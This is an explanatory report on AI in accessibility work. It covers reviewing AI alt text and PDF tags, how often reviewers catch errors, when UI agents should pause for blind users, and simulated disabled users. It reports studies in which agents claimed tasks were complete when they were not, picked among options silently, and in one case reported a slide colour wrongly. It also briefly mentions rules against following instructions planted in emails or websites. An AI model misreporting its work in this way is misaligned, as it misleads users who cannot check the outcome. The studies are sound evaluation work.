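Mack et al. (2021) found that editing a draft could lead to worse alt text than writing it from scratch. Twelve Microsoft employees described pictures from their slides, first in a blank box and then in a box that already held PowerPoint's automatic description. The researchers rated the descriptions written from scratch 2.96 out of 4 on average and the edited drafts 2.38. Because the blank box always came first, some people may have put less effort into describing the same picture again. But several said they had taken the short draft as a guide to how much to write.

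One automatic draft described a woman sitting at a café table with an espresso as "A person sitting on a table". An author who had described the scene correctly from scratch edited the draft to "A young female person sitting on a table, smiling at the camera", adding details but keeping the mistake. Eight of 11 authors rated the original draft acceptable, while all the screen reader users who judged it rejected it. Those users also heard the authors' own descriptions, which probably exposed the error.

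PowerPoint's 2021 drafts were far cruder than today's, so the drop in quality may not recur. Current drafts may instead make descriptions too long. In the university study, AI-assisted descriptions averaged 141 words, compared with 104 for unaided ones. In *AI-generated alt-text*, a presentation for US government staff, Larrimore and Verigan (2023) warn that longer descriptions aren't always better.

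Blind readers' opinions are largely missing from these comparisons. Raters in the university study were recruited for their knowledge of HCI, and Mack et al. interviewed only six screen reader users. In *VideoA11y* (2025), GPT-4V's video descriptions scored higher than those by novice human writers when the model followed professional guidelines, but the 150 raters were sighted. These studies suggest that AI can outperform hurried or inexperienced writers, but they don't show whether blind readers would notice a difference between edited and unedited drafts.

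### Editing a converted PDF

PDF tags are easier to score, because an expert can count how many are correct. In *Towards More Accessible Scientific PDFs for People with Visual Impairments*, Schmitt-Koopmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people to make a three-page scientific PDF accessible. Participants had 20 minutes with Adobe Acrobat Pro and 20 minutes with PAVE 2.0, the researchers' own prototype, which splits the job into eight steps such as reading order, headings and tables. The table gives the average score across 13 criteria.

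| Tool | Automatic tags alone | Edited by experienced users | Edited by novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Acrobat Pro | 37.5% | 42.0% | 39.2% |
| PAVE 2.0 | 56.9% | 80.1% | 75.2% |

Twenty minutes of work in Acrobat added less than five percentage points, even for experienced users. Acrobat had tagged every figure correctly, but after editing, only 56% of the figures in the experienced users' files and 40% in the novices' were still tagged correctly. Several experienced users had deleted many of the automatic tags to redo them by hand, then ran out of time.

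PAVE probably did better partly because its steps sent people to each kind of tag in turn, and partly because its controls were simpler. One of the researchers who developed it also scored the files, so an independent test would be useful. The scores cover only whether a figure had alt text, not whether the text was good.

Reading order remained a problem in both tools. Most participants didn't review or correct the automatic order, and in Acrobat the first page was wrong in 17 of 19 files. In PAVE it was wrong in 15, usually because people put the whole left column before the right. This order placed a citation notice from the foot of the left column in the middle of a paragraph. A sighted editor might see nothing wrong with the page, but a screen reader user would hear the notice interrupt the paragraph.

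Files made by specialists can be just as poor. Schmitt-Koopmann and colleagues scored tagged papers from three conferences where accessibility researchers publish, and the average scores were between 46% and 48%.

### Why reviewers miss fluent errors

Automation bias can explain why an editor accepts a wrong description of a picture she can see. One university staff member said of GPT-4o's better drafts, "I did not feel like adding my own stuff." But an editor who doesn't understand a graph may accept a false reading of it because she can't tell that it is false. More attention would help with automation bias, but this editor needs help from someone who can read the graph.

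Medical researchers have measured missed errors more directly. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, which suggests a detection rate of about 25% to 35%. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error.

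These doctors had the expertise that the university staff lacked and still missed errors, so expertise alone doesn't prevent missed errors. The results don't prove automation bias, because the doctors might have missed the same errors in a colleague's draft.

Another medical result is far better. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, or about 88%, after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. As with captions, some of the errors were probably easy to spot because they made no sense. Clinicians may also remember the conversation.

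Alt text editors can see the picture, which should help, but fluent prose may make errors harder to notice. Their detection rate could plausibly fall anywhere between the two medical results. *For the record* also notes that omissions are hard to find because the reviewer has to recognise what is missing. An editor could approve a chart description that covers every bar but omits the warning printed underneath.

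### What might help reviewers notice more

Writing a description before reading the draft gives the editor something to compare it with. Mack et al. show that this isn't enough. One writer described a festival crowd as dressed in white and red, then accepted the automatic description "A large crowd of people" for the same photo. The editor also has to compare the two versions. For a long document, she may not have time to write her own version of every description. She could instead note the one fact the reader needs, such as the highest value in a chart, and then look for it in the draft.

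Checklists have some indirect support. Mack et al. also tested text boxes with suggestions about what to include. Across 24 images, these led to better descriptions than the ordinary PowerPoint box in 12 cases, equal ones in nine and worse ones in three. Five participants said the suggestions made them look more closely at the image or add more detail. But the test measured how well people wrote descriptions, so it can't show that a checklist would help them find a false statement in a fluent draft.

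Training might help too. A11y Paradise's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of STEM Images Captioning* summarises a study in which one introductory session improved computer science students' descriptions and their ability to judge descriptions written by others.

A manager can measure detection by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewer finds. If an editor finds 14 of 20, her estimated detection rate is 70%, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The manager then has to remove the six errors she missed before publication. Biro and colleagues used faulty drafts to measure performance in a similar way, but they didn't test whether knowing about planted errors makes reviewers more careful. It seems likely that it does, at least until reviewers get used to it.

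### How long a proper check takes

Editing a PDF in PAVE took novices about six minutes a page and experienced users slightly longer. At six minutes a page, a 200-page textbook would take 20 hours. Around 80% of participants considered two to five minutes a page acceptable, so PAVE was too slow for many of them at first.

The medical studies suggest that AI drafts don't reliably save time once people check them. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians had to edit nearly all AI-drafted replies in real-world pilots. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that, in a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 conversations,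 drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work.

Unneeded drafts also add to the reviewer's work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system that generated a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. Staff used only 19.4% of the drafts. Similarly, if a publisher generates alt text for every decorative border and repeated logo, an editor has to read and delete it. DAISY's software can skip images below a chosen size, which avoids some of this work.

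The university staff saved at least 30 minutes on four figures, partly by checking very little. A manager should therefore be cautious about their speed.

### Checking every draft, a sample or the riskiest

Suppose a publisher has 1,000 drafts, 220 of which contain one error each, and an editor who catches 70% of the errors she looks at. If she reviews everything, the number left is:

errors left = 220 × (1 − 0.70) = 66

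If the editor reviews a random tenth of the batch, she will see about 22 errors and catch about 15, leaving about 205. Sampling corrects few errors by itself, but it helps the publisher decide whether to review the whole batch. For example, the publisher might decide in advance to check everything if the sample contains more than five errors. This batch would almost certainly exceed that limit, and full review would reduce the total to 66. If a better model made only 20 errors in 1,000 drafts, the editor would find one or two in the sample, and the publisher could reasonably stop there, with about 19 errors left.

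A sample also underestimates the error rate, because the editor misses some of the errors in it. If she finds 15 errors in 100 drafts, the rate appears to be 15%. Dividing by her 70% detection rate gives about 21%, close to the true rate of 22%.

In a risk-based review, the editor checks every draft where a mistake could do real harm, such as charts, instructions and medicine labels, plus a sample of the rest. Suppose 250 of the drafts are high-risk and contain 120 of the errors, and each check takes two minutes. The table compares the options, including a second editor who catches 70% of the errors the first one missed.

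| Review | Checks | Hours | Errors left | Left in high-risk drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 220 | 120 |
| Random tenth | 100 | 3 | 205 | 112 |
| High-risk drafts and a tenth of the rest | 325 | 11 | 129 | 36 |
| The same, with a second editor for high-risk drafts | 575 | 19 | 104 | 11 |
| Every draft once | 1,000 | 33 | 66 | 36 |

Full review leaves the fewest errors overall, but risk-based review leaves no more errors in the high-risk drafts and takes a third of the time. Using some of the time saved for a second editor cuts the serious errors further, to 11. The second editor should describe the key facts before seeing the approved draft, so that her opinion is independent. If she caught only 30% of what the first editor missed, 25 serious errors would remain.

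The detection rate matters as much as the number of checks. If the editor caught only 30% of errors, close to the doctors' rate in Biro's simulation, reviewing all 1,000 drafts would take her 33 hours and leave 154 errors. An editor who caught 70% would leave fewer errors after 11 hours.

Risk-based review also depends on sorting the images correctly. If software files a photo of a pill bottle under "household objects", the editor may never check its description. Reviewing a random tenth of the low-risk drafts gives the editor some chance of noticing such mistakes. If the editor finds one, the publisher should check the rest of that category.

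### Who is qualified to review

A subject expert can judge whether a description of a specialist figure is true. In the university study, staff members' years of experience in disability services did not predict how highly the HCI experts rated their descriptions. Staff who felt more confident in their unaided descriptions tended to get lower ratings, so a publisher shouldn't use an editor's confidence to decide which drafts need an expert.

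Finding and paying experts takes time and money. For *AI and Accessibility*, expert annotators reviewed 533 images from 16 science and technology books, and the researchers limited the selection partly to keep the manual review manageable. The author of a figure is often the cheapest expert available. Das, Fiannaca and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *From Provenance to Aberrations* that people who create pictures with AI are well placed to describe them. But authors don't always know what a screen reader user needs. In Mack et al.'s interviews, half of the screen reader users wanted alt text to explain the image's purpose on the slide, but few authors thought of that.

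A blind reader can judge whether a description is useful. She can explain what she learned from the page, point out what is missing or repeated, and notice when a PDF reads in the wrong order. She may also catch a claim that contradicts the text, but she can't confirm the height of a bar in a chart. A chart in a medical textbook therefore needs both a blind reviewer and a subject expert. As with Easy Read, the expert should correct the facts first. A blind student or doctor can then try to answer a question using only the description, and the expert should recheck any later changes.

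This kind of review isn't practical for every photograph on a news site. The picture editor who chose the image can usually check both its content and its purpose, and blind readers can test a sample to find recurring faults. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025) argues that people should write the alt text, with AI making suggestions. This makes sense for a picture editor, but the university study suggests that staff describing unfamiliar figures may do better with an AI draft than without one. The article also asks platforms to give readers a way to report errors and to label AI-generated alt text, which can give blind readers a reason to ask about a description, though it doesn't show which detail is wrong.

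## When should an AI agent stop and ask a disabled user?

An AI agent should stop and ask a disabled user when her request leaves a real choice open, and before it does something she can't easily undo. It should also stop at the end to tell her what it actually did. Otherwise it should usually carry on, because every question takes time, and after too many she can get into the habit of pressing "yes" without listening.

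A UI agent acts while its user waits, so nobody reviews its actions first, as an editor would review a draft. A sighted user can watch the pointer move across the page and step in, but a blind user mostly depends on what the agent tells her. If it doesn't stop and ask, she may never learn that there was a decision to make.

### Tasks that only looked finished

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a UI agent to four blind or low-vision people for a week. None had used a UI agent before. The agent was a modified version of TaxyAI, an open-source browser extension, and ran on GPT-4. The researchers instructed the agent to ask before risky steps such as paying for an order.

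The participants entered 638 queries. Some were greetings, questions about a website or requests that the site couldn't fulfil, such as booking a hotel on the website of the US retailer Target. That left 576 feasible tasks on 40 platforms. The agent reported completing 484 of them, and the researchers then checked the actual outcomes.

| What the researchers found | Tasks | Share of 484 |
|---|---|---|
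| The agent had completed the task correctly | 189 | 39% |
| The agent had made a mistake in carrying it out | 113 | 23% |
| The request was incomplete or vague, and the agent didn't ask | 107 | 22% |
| Several options fitted the request, and the agent picked one | 75 | 15% |

In the last two groups, which totaled 182 tasks, the agent guessed. When a user asked for a flight without giving a date or class, the agent kept whatever the form already contained. When several sparkling waters shared the lowest price, it added one to the cart.

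Some guesses did no harm, since someone who likes all the flavours loses nothing when the agent picks lime. If the users would have been happy with all 182 guesses, the agent's success rate would be 77% instead of 39%, so the true rate lies somewhere between the two. The users could seldom have made the choice themselves, because in follow-up interviews participants had not known in 95% of such cases that other options existed. "I wouldn't even know there were multiple choices available at the same price," one said. The 95% is a rough figure because the interviews focused on 24 tasks, half of them ambiguous.

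Participants still liked the agent. In the interviews, they completed 40% of tasks with it, taking 42 seconds per task, compared with 25% and 217 seconds with a screen reader alone. They wanted it to keep doing the tedious work but to tell them when there was a choice to make.

### How Morae decides to pause

Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses for such choices. It extends the same browser extension and runs on GPT-4o. Suppose a user on Target's website types "add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to my cart". At each step, the model receives her request, a screenshot, a simplified copy of the page's code and a record of what it has done so far. It then works through four stages:

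1. It carries out the critical actions, which apply what the user has already said or reveal details she would need. Here it searches for sparkling water, limits the results to sweetened ones and sorts them by price.
2. It tests the request for ambiguity. The model writes questions such as "Do several products share the lowest price?" and answers each with yes, no, unanswerable or not important. A single yes makes the request ambiguous.
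3. It checks whether it knows enough to offer a useful choice. If three waters cost the same, the user will probably want to hear their flavours and ratings.
4. It chooses what to do next from the table below.

| Critical actions done? | Ambiguous? | Enough known to offer a choice? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not yet relevant | Not yet relevant | Carry out the critical actions |
| Yes | No | Not needed | Continue with the task |
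| Yes | Yes | No | Gather more details |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Pause and describe the options |

Morae avoids pointless questions by sorting by price before asking about flavour. If it asked first, the user might choose berry and then learn that it costs twice as much as lime. If only one water has the lowest price, Morae doesn't need to ask.

### How often it pauses at the right moment

Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause, and ran each task three times. They compared it with OpenAI Operator, a commercial UI agent, and with simpler versions of their own method. Precision and recall work for pauses much as they do for accessibility scanners:

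precision = pauses at the right step ÷ all pauses

recall = pauses at the right step ÷ (pauses at the right step + missed pauses)

An agent with low precision interrupts needlessly or too soon, while one with low recall makes choices without asking. In the table, an agent succeeds on a task that needed a pause if it stops at the step the researchers had marked, and on any other task if it finishes without pausing.

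| Agent | Precision | Recall | Success when a pause was needed | Success when no pause was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morae | 59.7% | 69.8% | 65.6% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI Operator | 58.7% | 59.1% | 50.8% | 55.5% |
| Morae's ambiguity questions without its planning | 32.6% | 57.9% | 41.1% | 27.9% |
| A plain instruction to pause when unsure | 60.0% | 18.6% | 18.0% | 33.1% |

A model told simply to ask when the user's preferences were unclear missed about four in five of the pauses it should have made. Generating questions at every step caught far more of them, but many of the resulting pauses came too early or weren't needed. Adding planning that puts critical actions first nearly doubled precision.

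Morae and Operator have almost the same precision but differ greatly in how often they interrupt the user. The approximate counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the researchers' definitions.

| Outcome | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| **128 tasks that needed a pause** | | |
| Paused at the right step | 84 | 65 |
| Paused too early | 8 | 18 |
| Paused too late or never | 36 | 45 |
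| **128 tasks that needed no pause** | | |
| Finished without pausing | 57 | 71 |
| Paused anyway | 49 | 28 |
| Failed without pausing | 22 | 29 |

Morae had better recall than Operator, but it also interrupted more of the tasks that needed no pause (38%, compared with 22% for Operator). This is why Operator did better on straightforward tasks. An early pause can still be useful, since a user might be glad to hear a question one step sooner than the researchers had planned.

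The test also contained an unusually high share of tasks that needed a pause. An experienced user who gives fuller instructions might leave a real choice open in only one task out of ten. At the same rates, Morae would pause about 416 times in 1,000 such tasks, and only 66 of those pauses (16%) would come at the right moment. An agent that suits a beginner could therefore irritate her as she gains experience.

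### What ten users gained from the pauses

Ten BLV people who had never used a UI agent then tried Morae, Operator and a version of TaxyAI that ran on GPT-4o. They used each agent to attempt nine tasks on Target, Google Calendar and Google Docs, such as adding the highest-rated beer to a cart or inserting page numbers. The table gives averages, with ratings out of 7.

| Result | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
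|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Seconds per task | 56 | 87 | 129 |
| Awareness of results | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Confidence in using it independently | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.6 |

Participants' choices also varied more with Morae. The researchers measured this with entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log(p)

Here p is the probability that a user selects a particular option. If every user ends up with the same beer, the entropy is zero. The entropy was 0.22 for TaxyAI, 0.86 for Operator and 1.58 for Morae, which suggests that Morae's users more often got what they wanted rather than the first item on a list.

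Morae took about six and a half minutes longer than Operator over nine tasks, but the average participant completed 1.6 more tasks and made about one more choice that suited them. Most people would probably accept the extra time when booking a flight or a hotel, though perhaps not for a small purchase such as sparkling water.

Morae's advantage over Operator can't be attributed to the pauses alone. Morae also ran in the user's own browser, played sounds as it worked and offered choices as accessible forms. Operator showed pictures of a browser running elsewhere, which made it hard for participants to check the outcome with their own screen readers. The tasks also came from the set the researchers had used in their technical test. Two hours is too short to show whether people would tire of the questions.

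### Choosing, approving and confirming

Morae pauses mostly to ask about the user's preferences. A user who sends an agent to buy a train ticket also needs two other kinds of checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | What the agent might ask or report | What it can catch | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between options | "Two trains to York cost £18. Do you want the 10:15 or the 10:40?" | A choice that doesn't suit her | Ensure that the agent selects the train she chose |
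| Approving an irreversible act | "Buy a non-refundable single to York, Friday at 10:15, for £18?" | A wrong date or price before she pays | Tell her about trains the agent never mentioned |
| Confirming the result | "The site shows a booking for Friday at 10:15 and has emailed the ticket." | A purchase that failed or went wrong | Undo a non-refundable purchase |

A user who relies on the agent's spoken summary can catch a mistake only if the summary matches the form. Suppose she asks for a Friday ticket and the agent selects Saturday by mistake. If the agent takes its summary from her request, it will say "Friday", she will approve, and the site will sell her a ticket for Saturday. To avoid this, the agent should read the date from the form immediately before it clicks "Buy".

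She should also be able to check the form with her own screen reader. She can read the date field on an accessible page herself, unlike a detail in a photograph. This is a big advantage of an agent that works in her own browser, but she loses it when the site is inaccessible, and that inaccessibility may be why she wanted the agent.

### Agents that stop one click short

Confirming the result matters because agents often leave the last step undone. In *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks on Windows computers. They gave the same tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5, once with a mouse and keyboard, once with only a keyboard and once with the screen magnified to 150%.

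| Who did the tasks | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 99% | 92 seconds |
| BLV people | 85% | 211 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, mouse and keyboard | 78.3% | 325 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, keyboard only | 41.7% | 651 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, magnified screen | 28.3% | 1,072 seconds |

The BLV participants routinely checked before committing to an action. They waited for the screen reader to finish speaking, repeated an action to confirm its outcome, and listened for messages such as "Saved" or "Submitted". However, the agent sometimes completed every intermediate step but left out the final click in all three conditions, such as when it set up a PDF export without pressing "Save".

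The keyboard-only agent is a poor stand-in for a blind person because it could see the whole screen and couldn't use the screen reader's speech. But after a dialog box appeared, it often kept sending commands to the wrong application, which would be a problem for an agent sharing a computer with someone who works by keyboard. When such an agent pauses to ask a question, it must stop sending commands, or it may type into the window where the user is trying to answer.

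*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday use of a screen-reader-friendly Windows agent that ran on GPT-5. Eight blind people gave it 1,258 commands over three weeks, and it completed 52.5% of them. It partly completed another 431, about a third, finishing an average of 68% of the necessary steps before it failed. For example, it might change a font to Arial but not change the size, or choose PDF as the file type but not press "Save". In one case it didn't recognise that it had already created a new spreadsheet tab, so it kept creating more.

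The researchers replayed the commands with four other models, and none did better than GPT-5. Newer models have come out since, so the failure rates may have fallen. But a half-finished task is still hard to notice without sight, particularly if the agent reports that the task is done.

"Report.pdf is now in your Documents folder" is a much better confirmation than "Done" because the user can open the folder and check, provided that the agent has looked for the file and isn't just assuming that its click worked. Peng and colleagues describe one failure in which Operator reported that it had turned a slide purple when the slide was light blue. For visual results like this, Morae lets users ask a second model to check, although two models can make the same mistake.

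### Which actions need approval?

Participants in Kodandaram and colleagues' study wanted the agent to ask before deleting content, modifying files, changing settings or handling sensitive information. "I want it to ask me before clicking something important," one said. Some didn't let it handle banking or passwords at all, so the 52.5% covers only tasks that people were willing to give it.

In their 2025 field study, Peng and colleagues used confirmation rules from a public collection of system prompts. The rules required the agent to ask for approval before the final step of any task with effects outside the conversation, such as a purchase, a deletion, a message or an appointment. It was not allowed to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding an item to a cart. It also had to ask before following instructions found in an email or on a website, because criminals can plant text there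 to take control of an agent.

These rules protect the user's money better than her preferences. Putting sparkling water in the cart is an intermediate step, so the agent may choose the flavour without asking her. At checkout she will hear what she is about to buy, but not the other options. A company can therefore follow a strict approval rule and still let its agent make most of the choices.

Under the same rules, the agent must hand control back to the user when it reaches a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. If the puzzle is visual, this gives a blind user a task she can't do. A better agent would look for an audio version or offer a handover to a sighted helper.

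Products differ in when they ask for confirmation, and a company can change those rules in any update. Kodandaram and colleagues mention Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini Spark as emerging agents, but they tested models inside their own prototype, so their results don't show when either product asks for approval. A user can find out with a harmless test, such as telling the agent to send her an email or delete an empty file. She should repeat the test after a major update and before she trusts the agent with a payment.

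An agent doesn't need to ask before some actions if it can undo them. The blind and low-vision participants in the A11y-CUA study wanted an easy way to undo an agent's actions. If the agent can put a moved file back, it can move the file first and tell the user afterwards. It can't take back an email that someone has already read, so it should always ask before sending one.

### When too many questions make users careless

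Approval fatigue is the habit of accepting prompts without considering them, because there have been so many. Unlike automation bias, it can occur even when the user doesn't trust the agent at all and just wants the questions to stop.

It can make a cautious agent less safe than a more selective one. If a user who considers a prompt always spots the problem, then:

share of bad steps stopped = share that trigger a prompt × share of prompts she considers

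Recall, the share of bad steps an agent asks about before taking them, is a poor target for a designer on its own, because a user who gets too many prompts may not consider them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent asks before every bad step, but also before so many harmless ones that the user considers only half of its prompts. She stops 1.00 × 0.50, or 50%, of the bad steps. If another agent asks before only 70% of the bad steps, but she considers 95% of its prompts, she stops 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67%.

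*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study, found that software practitioners adjusted how closely they watched an agent based on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. The agent's displayed reasoning helped only if they could keep up with it and understand it.

Constant supervision also has drawbacks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they didn't intend, such as a fee hidden in the terms and conditions. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the trick when they supervised an agent. But they also focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page, found the work more mentally demanding, and felt less in control. They had to follow the agent's written plan and its live actions side by side. That would probably be even harder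 for a screen reader user, who would have to listen to one after the other.

An agent can ask fewer questions without taking more decisions away from the user. When a flight request lacks a date, a ticket type and a travel class, Morae puts all three in one form. An agent could also remember that the user always wants an aisle seat, but it shouldn't treat one approved payment as permission for the next.

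Peng and colleagues suggest scoring each step by how uncertain the agent is and how sensitive the action is for that user, and pausing when the score passes a threshold. A payment would trigger a pause much more readily than scrolling. One of their participants was happy to let the agent proceed alone but thought other blind people would want more pauses, so users should be able to adjust the threshold.

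### What a guide robot's users wanted to do themselves

A setting that suits a user on the first day may not suit them three weeks later. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which six blind or low-vision people walked through a Tokyo museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot once a week for three weeks. When people or objects blocked the way, the robot stopped and GPT-4o described the obstacle in a sentence. The user could wait, deal with the obstacle themselves, or press a button to have the robot say "Excuse me, please move" or ask for help.

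The table shows how often each participant let the robot do the talking.

| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0% | 57% | 13% |
| P2 | 83% | 88% | 93% |
| P3 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| P4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| P5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| P6 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

P4 found it hard to approach strangers and was glad to leave it to the robot every time. P1 had always wanted to do what sighted people do and preferred to speak for himself, but he used the robot's voice when the museum was too noisy for people to hear him. *CMU Study Shows How Blind People Share Control With Robots* (Lindahl, 2026) quotes Hata as saying that such choices vary "from moment to moment". Settings fixed after the first session would have been wrong for half of the group.

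The study also gives some evidence on repeated alerts. Based on the published figures, the group acted on 46% of 67 obstacle alerts in the first week and 50% of 140 in the third, so the group as a whole showed no sign of becoming less responsive as alerts increased. One participant did become more selective, acting on 71% of 7 alerts in the first week and 39% of 28 in the last. This evidence is limited because there were only three sessions, the researchers staged some of the obstacles, and a robot that has stopped in front of you is harder to ignore than a dialog box.

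Ignoring an alert was often sensible. Participants learned that when the robot edged back and forth, it was still looking for a way through, so they waited. Some alerts also repeated an earlier message about the same crowd. A UI agent should likewise make progress updates sound different from requests for an answer, and ask each question only once.

The explanation also has to be correct. The robot often mistook a queue for a crowd. A user who believed it might have told people to move when she should have joined the queue.

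Some people would rather do the task themselves, with help. "I may not want it to do the whole task for me," said one participant in Kodandaram and colleagues' study. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents AskEase, which gives screen reader users one instruction at a time and leaves every action to them. Twelve people completed an average of 1.5 out of two Word and Excel tasks with AskEase, compared with 0.5 using their usual tools. Its instructions sometimes included menu options that didn't exist, but a user who can't find a menu learns that something is wrong before anything has changed in her document.

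### Making a pause work with a screen reader

A pause helps only if the user notices it, understands the question and can answer it. A message such as "Multiple options found. Continue?" leaves out the information she needs to decide. In the sparkling water example, the agent could say: "Three waters cost $1.19. Lime has 4.6 stars, berry 4.4 and peach 3.9. Which would you like?" All three cost the same, so she needs to hear the price only once.

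Morae plays different sounds when it clicks, types, finishes an action or needs an answer, so the user can do something else until it needs her answer. It then builds a form with headings, labelled text fields and radio buttons, and tells her which values the website has already filled in. One participant in the study wanted to customise the sounds, and another wanted vibration as well.

The prompt should stay open until the user answers. The safety warning in ChatGPT's live video mode disappeared before screen reader users could reach it, and an approval request that did the same would be worse. The keyboard focus should move to the question and return to its previous place afterwards, as it does in AskEase. For a payment or deletion, the focus shouldn't start on the "Approve" button, because someone who is typing when the prompt appears could press Enter and approve a purchase before hearing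 the question.

For people with other disabilities, the effort of answering may matter more than the sound. The SpeakFaster tester who typed with his eyes would need well over a minute to type "the lime one, please", but he could answer with a single key if the agent numbered the options.

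## Can simulated users replace disabled people in design research?

Simulated users can't yet replace disabled people in design research. They can help a team rehearse a study or spot a possible barrier early. But when researchers compared them with real people in 2025 and 2026, the simulated users' answers mostly resembled the underlying model's default responses or textbook descriptions.

### Three uses of AI in user research

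Suppose a bank is redesigning its app. Its user experience (UX) researchers could use AI in three ways.

| What the AI does | Example | What a person must check |
|---|---|---|
| Plays a user and answers interview questions | "You are blind and use a screen reader. How would you pay this bill?" | Whether real blind customers would answer or act that way |
| Inspects the interface against usability rules | It reports that customers can't cancel a payment | Whether the problem exists, and what the AI missed |
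| Sorts and summarises what real participants said | It groups 20 interviews into themes such as "trouble logging in" | Whether the quotations are accurate and the themes leave anything out |

Simulated interviews are the hardest to check because there is no original to compare them with. A researcher can check other AI output against the payment screen or an interview transcript. To find out whether a simulated customer is realistic, the bank has to interview the disabled people the simulation was meant to replace.

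### A simulated person with low vision

In *Not There Yet*, Natalie, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people with low vision to describe up to 25 pictures and answer six multiple-choice questions about each, such as what colour someone's hair was. They then asked GPT-4o to answer as each participant would. The table shows how often its multiple-choice answers matched the participant's.

| What the prompt contained | Agreement with participants |
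|---|---|
| An assistant with full vision | 59% |
| An assistant with an unspecified visual impairment | 59% |
| A blind assistant, with no picture | 35% |
| The participant's diagnosis or a fuller account of their vision | 59% |
| The participant's answers about other pictures, without vision information | 59% |
| Vision information and the participant's answers about one similar picture | 70% |

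The 59% agreement is less impressive than it looks. Participants answered 60.4% of the questions correctly, so an answer key would have agreed with them about as often. GPT-4o's answers were close to that key, with 92% correct even when its prompt included a visual impairment.

The "blind" version answered "I can't tell" every time, which matched about a third of the participants' answers. So participants usually knew when they couldn't see something and seldom chose a wrong answer.

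GPT-4o's written descriptions were also too detailed. Some included details after stating that they were impossible to make out. One description of a table mentioned plates, food, possible utensils and a background that might be tiles.

Agreement improved most when the prompt combined facts about a participant's vision with a sample of their real answers. Researchers need about 15 minutes with each person to collect both, so this kind of simulation still depends on disabled participants. Natalie and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to research with users.

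### Newer models and simple rules

Better models haven't solved the problem. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) tested Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol with personas, which are short descriptions of a person for the model to act out. It compared the results with data from real people and with a simple alternative that used no more facts than the persona.

| Task | Real people | Simple alternative | Result with a persona |
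|---|---|---|---|
| Read sentences in smaller and smaller print | 56 people with low vision | Assume the reader's limit equals their eye-chart score | Gemini and Opus did slightly worse than the alternative, and Sol about the same |
| Put coloured caps in order of hue | 39 colour-blind people | Use the textbook order for each type of colour blindness, which scores 60 out of 60 | Opus scored 44, Gemini 37 and Sol 13 |
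| Choose the better line break in subtitles | About 90 viewers, some of them deaf or hard of hearing | Ask the same model without a persona | The persona brought no model closer to the viewers' choices |

In the reading task, the models mostly copied the eye-chart score from the prompt. This gives the wrong answer for many people with macular disease, which damages the centre of the retina, because they may recognise single letters at a size at which they can't read a sentence. The models didn't predict who would read worse than their score, even though the persona included each reader's diagnosis and contrast sensitivity, from which a simple statistical formula could predict this to some extent.

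In the colour task, Gemini and Opus ordered the caps correctly for green-blind viewers every time, but for red-blind viewers Gemini succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts and Opus in 7. When they failed, they usually gave the green-blind order instead. An earlier paper, *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (2025), found that models defaulted to normal colour vision even when given descriptions or visual examples of colour blindness.

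The subtitle results show how a bad simulation can pass a test. All 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, and every persona chose two lines as well, so a team that compared only those two groups would have seen perfect agreement. But the models also chose two lines when given no persona, and they gave the same answer for hearing English speakers, only 14 out of 27 of whom preferred two lines.

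The personas also varied far less than people do. Some viewers chose the better-split subtitle in 23% of trials and others chose it in all of them, while Opus chose it every time for every persona. Running 50 such personas would therefore mostly produce the same opinion.

Chen's study used short, standard personas, so more detailed ones might do better. Some of the human groups were also small, with only four blue-blind people in the colour data.

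### Describing blur and showing it

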